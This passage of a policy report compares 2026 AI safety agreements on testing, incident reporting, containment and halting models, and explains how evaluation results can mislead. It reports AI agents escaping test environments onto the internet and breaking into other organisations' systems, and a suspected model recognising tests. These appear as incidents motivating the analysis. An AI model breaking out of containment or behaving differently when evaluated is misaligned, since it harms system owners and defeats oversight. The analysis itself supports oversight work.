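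The wording on incidents is much weaker. Governments, researchers and developers say they are committed to early warning systems, but in the detailed passage they only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Britain and Canada promise they "will" share more information and hold regular exchanges on new capabilities and testing methods. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The American and British institutes promised each other more in 2024, when they agreed to test models together, and they then did so twice.

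In the White House Accord, as Mascellino reports it, companies "should" set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work
3. an external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing independently
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find

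The companies committed to these measures whether or not they ever become law.

Pax Silica's founding declaration mostly states shared beliefs. Its members "believe in" mobilising private industry and "seek scalable approaches" to supply chain security. In the San Francisco Declaration, they agreed to treat protecting supply chains as a "shared endeavour", according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). That declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

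No signatory appears to face a penalty for breaking any of these agreements. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

For coordination failures, the agreements' lack of penalties may matter less than their vagueness. As Torges explained, an agreement between partners who want the same thing largely enforces itself once everyone knows its terms. It doesn't need penalties, but it has to be specific enough for each partner to know what the others will do. An agreement resolves the volunteer's dilemma by specifying who will act, which a joint promise to share responsibility doesn't do.

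### Five questions for each agreement

The earlier cases suggest five things that partners need to know about each other. The last column below refers to Pax Silica's founding declaration.

| | Paris Declaration | UK–Canada | White House Accord | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test a model? | No named tester. Developers support independent evaluators "where appropriate". | Nobody. The institutes are exploring coordinated tests. | The company monitors its model, and an auditor checks the controls. | Not covered |
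| Who must be told of an incident, and how soon? | No named recipient. Information should be "timely". | No duty to report incidents. Sensitive information can go through intelligence channels. | The company's own board committee. No time limit. | Not covered |
| Who keeps a model contained during tests? | Not covered | Not covered | The company, which should stop its models from entering systems in unintended ways | Not covered |
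| Whose results do others accept? | Nobody has to accept any. Members publish findings in a common format. | Nobody has to accept any. Common standards should help each side recognise good security practice. | Not covered | Not covered |
| Who can call a halt? | The developer, for models it controls | Not covered | Nobody outside the company | Not covered |

Pax Silica's blanks are no criticism of it, because it was meant for other problems. The blanks and vague answers elsewhere matter more.

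In the Paris Declaration, the developers promised to support independent evaluation of their models only where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing practice. Under existing practice, the company chooses who gets early access, subject to requests from the White House. A government that reads the declaration could still reasonably expect an independent evaluator to have examined a new Anthropic or OpenAI model. But if the declaration had been in force in September, Anthropic could have withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI without clearly breaking it.

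On incidents, the Paris text leaves room for the missing check described at the beginning of this report. It covers sharing information between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. A developer whose agent breaks into a foreign ministry could therefore tell only its own government and think that was enough, while that government assumes the developer has told the ministry. The ministry may hear nothing, even though the developer and its government have shared information. The word "timely" also wouldn't settle how long a delay is acceptable. OpenAI, which later signed the declaration, could have called its four-week delay in warning Services Australia timely because it was still checking the facts.

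The wording could be more specific. The International Health Regulations, which Mengesha recommends as a precedent, give a state 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization once it has assessed an outbreak as a possible international emergency. States have sometimes missed this deadline, but everybody can tell when they do.

Governments that signed in Paris also made a less prominent promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers worried about systemic risks. These could help, because in several of the earlier cases somebody knew the important fact but the decision-makers did not. An OpenAI team, for example, had seen an agent reach the internet weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. An employee in that position could use such a channel to bypass managers who have not understood the warning. The channel would be slower than a phone call, and the employee would have to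 realise that the matter was serious.

The White House Accord is the clearest of the agreements on containment. It makes the company responsible for keeping its models out of other people's systems, which matches the policy Anthropic adopted after the Irregular incidents, when it decided to act as if it alone were responsible. A company could no longer use an outside firm's faulty test range as an excuse. But testers are not parties to the accord, so a government institute that runs a model on an open network has made no commitments under it.

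Only the Paris Declaration deals with stopping a model. The developers that signed it commit to fail-safe mechanisms for operations "within their control". Some of them, such as Mistral AI, publish the weights of their models and can't shut down copies that other people run. The declaration also doesn't specify who would decide on a joint halt if copies of a dangerous model were running at several companies in several countries. In the slow-response scenario, each government would still have to work out whether the others were about to act.

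### The December and January deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety |
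| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

These are the only firm dates in any of the four agreements. Outsiders will be able to check whether some of them are met, such as the New Year deadline for companies to announce a roadmap.

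However, the dates are for starting work, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to measure a company against. Each company will set its own minimum standards, at least until the six agree on common ones. They have promised to meet regularly to discuss these.

Under the accord, the auditors assess whether a company's controls work, not whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon. An ally could easily confuse the two. In January a British official may hear that a company "has an external auditor" and relax, although the auditor has not yet reported and may never test the model in question. NATO allies could make the same mistake about Maven's security accreditation. Each auditor could prevent most of these misunderstandings by publishing what it examined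 and when.

### The international network of institutes

The Paris signatories hope to make test results easier to compare, partly through the existing International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network started in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Only four of those ten (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) signed the Paris Declaration.

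The network's main practical work has been joint testing, in which several institutes examine the same models and compare results. In a small first exercise in 2024, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, mistakes about documents it had been given, and ability in several languages.

Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025. The institutes tested two models with published weights in ten languages, from English and French to Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to check whether the models protected privacy, refused to help with violent and non-violent crime, respected intellectual property, and resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Both an AI model and human reviewers graded the answers.

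The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the pattern depended on the type of harm. These results are less certain because the AI grader's reliability also varied across languages. An unreliable grader can create or hide differences between languages.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives harmful answers to 10 percent of prompts in both English and Telugu. If the grader recognises 95 percent of the harmful answers in English but only 60 percent in Telugu, the institutes will record harmful-answer rates of 9.5 percent for English and 6 percent for Telugu. The model will look safer in Telugu, although it is equally dangerous in both. An institute could correct such an error by having Telugu speakers grade a sample of the answers.

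In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests for hacking. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores, which can depend more on the test settings than on the model.

To see why, imagine that a model succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts at a hacking task. One institute gives it a single attempt at each of many such tasks and reports a success rate of 20 percent. Another allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, it will report

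$$1-(1-0.2)^{10} \approx 89\%$$

Both institutes have run the same tasks on the same model correctly, but their reports would lead a minister to opposite conclusions. The second figure is a better guide to what a patient attacker could do, while the first is closer to what an attacker could do when one failure would raise the alarm.

Chance alone can also produce a gap. If two institutes both allow one attempt and each runs 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their results is

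$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{50}} = 0.08$$

or 8 percentage points. They would differ by 16 points or more about one time in twenty, even with identical settings. An ally that sees one institute report 14 percent and another 28 percent shouldn't conclude that either did something wrong.

Joint exercises are an easy way to discover such differences before anybody has to act on a result, but they have relied heavily on models that anyone can download, which is a weakness. The network can help its members agree on how to test, but it cannot get them access to an unreleased American model, which AISI lacked in September.

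### Cooperation between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Companies could warn one another faster than governments can, if they are allowed to. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working on safety with its main competitors, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for several weeks. Kitson (2026) cites Bloomberg's report of this in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

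The companies do not appear to have published any terms, so outsiders can't tell whether they exchange test results, warn each other about incidents, or only hold meetings. It is also unclear whether AISI or its American counterpart receives anything they share, and there is no public evidence that a problem known to all three companies would reach AISI.

Antitrust law is one reason for caution, because it restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision to delay new products could look like an attempt to avoid competing. Lehane thought collective safety mattered more than first obtaining an exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, and the proposal had reportedly become part of a defence bill. It would probably help a company that wanted to warn its rivals about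 a hacking campaign, but would less obviously protect three companies that agreed to pause training together.

Lehane compared the arrangement to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. Airlines and manufacturers do share a great deal, but aviation also has public investigators who publish the causes of accidents and regulators who can ground an aircraft. The three AI companies have started with the private half of that system, which is still useful. If Anthropic had told its competitors in July what Mythos 5 did when it reached the internet, they might have checked their own tests sooner, although OpenAI had already learned the same lesson at Hugging Face.

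### Why Washington rejects global governance

The American absence from Paris fits a policy the administration has stated many times. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to centralise control over AI. He argued that a good future with AI depended on free citizens and sovereign nations, not on bureaucratic management. Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris that February that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.

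In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed an American-led declaration under Pax Silica that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI (MLex, 2026, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*). Vance said on the day of the industry accord that the administration also prefers working with AI companies at home to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu, summarising for Axios, wrote that the companies were told to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

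Some of this is persuasive. A world body on AI would include governments that want to slow American companies down for their own reasons. It might take years to agree on a test that the next model makes obsolete. A bad rule adopted everywhere is also harder to escape than a bad rule in one country.

But these are arguments against a central authority with power over AI, and the Paris Declaration doesn't create one. Its standards come from national authorities, and its signatories were only considering whether they needed a mechanism for cooperation on incidents. A government can reject global governance and still promise to notify an ally when an American AI agent breaks into the ally's computers. The United States remained sovereign after making much more demanding promises to share radar data and air defence procedures with NATO.

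The administration could reply that voluntary agreements tend to become binding. This worry has some basis, because the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will eventually become law. But it is a reason to keep a promise narrow, and a duty to notify the owner of a compromised computer would be very narrow.

### Common methods and shared blind spots

Even allies that accept international cooperation disagree about how similar their methods should be. The Paris signatories want a common framework with shared technical standards, tools and methods. Britain and Canada want interoperable standards, which is a weaker requirement because two different tests can be interoperable if each side can interpret the other's results.

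Most of the failures in the earlier sections support the case for common methods. "Custody", "ready" and "no internet access" each meant different things to the people who relied on them, or did not match the facts. If every institute used "tested for biological risk" to mean the same list of tasks, with the same number of attempts and the safeguards off, an ally would know what the testing had covered. Common methods also save money, which matters to a small institute that couldn't design its own tests.

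The argument against common tests is that every institute will miss the same flaws, which quickly reduces the value of a second tester, as the previous section showed. An AI developer may also train its models, deliberately or not, to do well on the tests that every institute uses.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose two institutes send their findings to an ally, and each finds 70 percent of serious flaws. With a common method that misses the same 20 percent of flaws every time, the pair finds 79 percent, as before. With fully independent methods the pair finds 91 percent, but the ally may misread or overlook some reports because the two institutes describe their work differently. If it fails to understand a share *r* of them, it learns of a given flaw with probability

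$$1-\big(1-0.7(1-r)\big)^2$$

| Share of reports the ally misunderstands | Flaws the ally learns about, with independent methods |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 5% | 89% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 23% | 79% |
| 40% | 66% |

The common method is therefore better only if the ally would otherwise misunderstand more than about 23 percent of the reports. That rate would be high for two institutes that talk every week, but perhaps not for two dozen governments that mostly read each other's summaries. The numbers are invented. Real methods are never fully independent, so the true threshold would be lower.

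Allies can combine the two approaches. Agreeing on definitions and a report format lowers *r* without requiring everyone to run the same test. The Paris promise to publish findings in a standardised format would do this if the format records the settings, the number of attempts and what the institute did not examine. Institutes could then keep different methods for most of their work and run a small set of identical tests to check that their results are similar, as medical laboratories do when they analyse the same blood sample to check their equipment.

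The risk of a common format is that busy testers may examine only the items on the form. Using different methods, however, won't protect against a flaw that affects them all. For example, if a model can recognise tests in general, as AISI's researchers suspected Opus 5.5 might, institutes using different methods could all wrongly report that it is safe.
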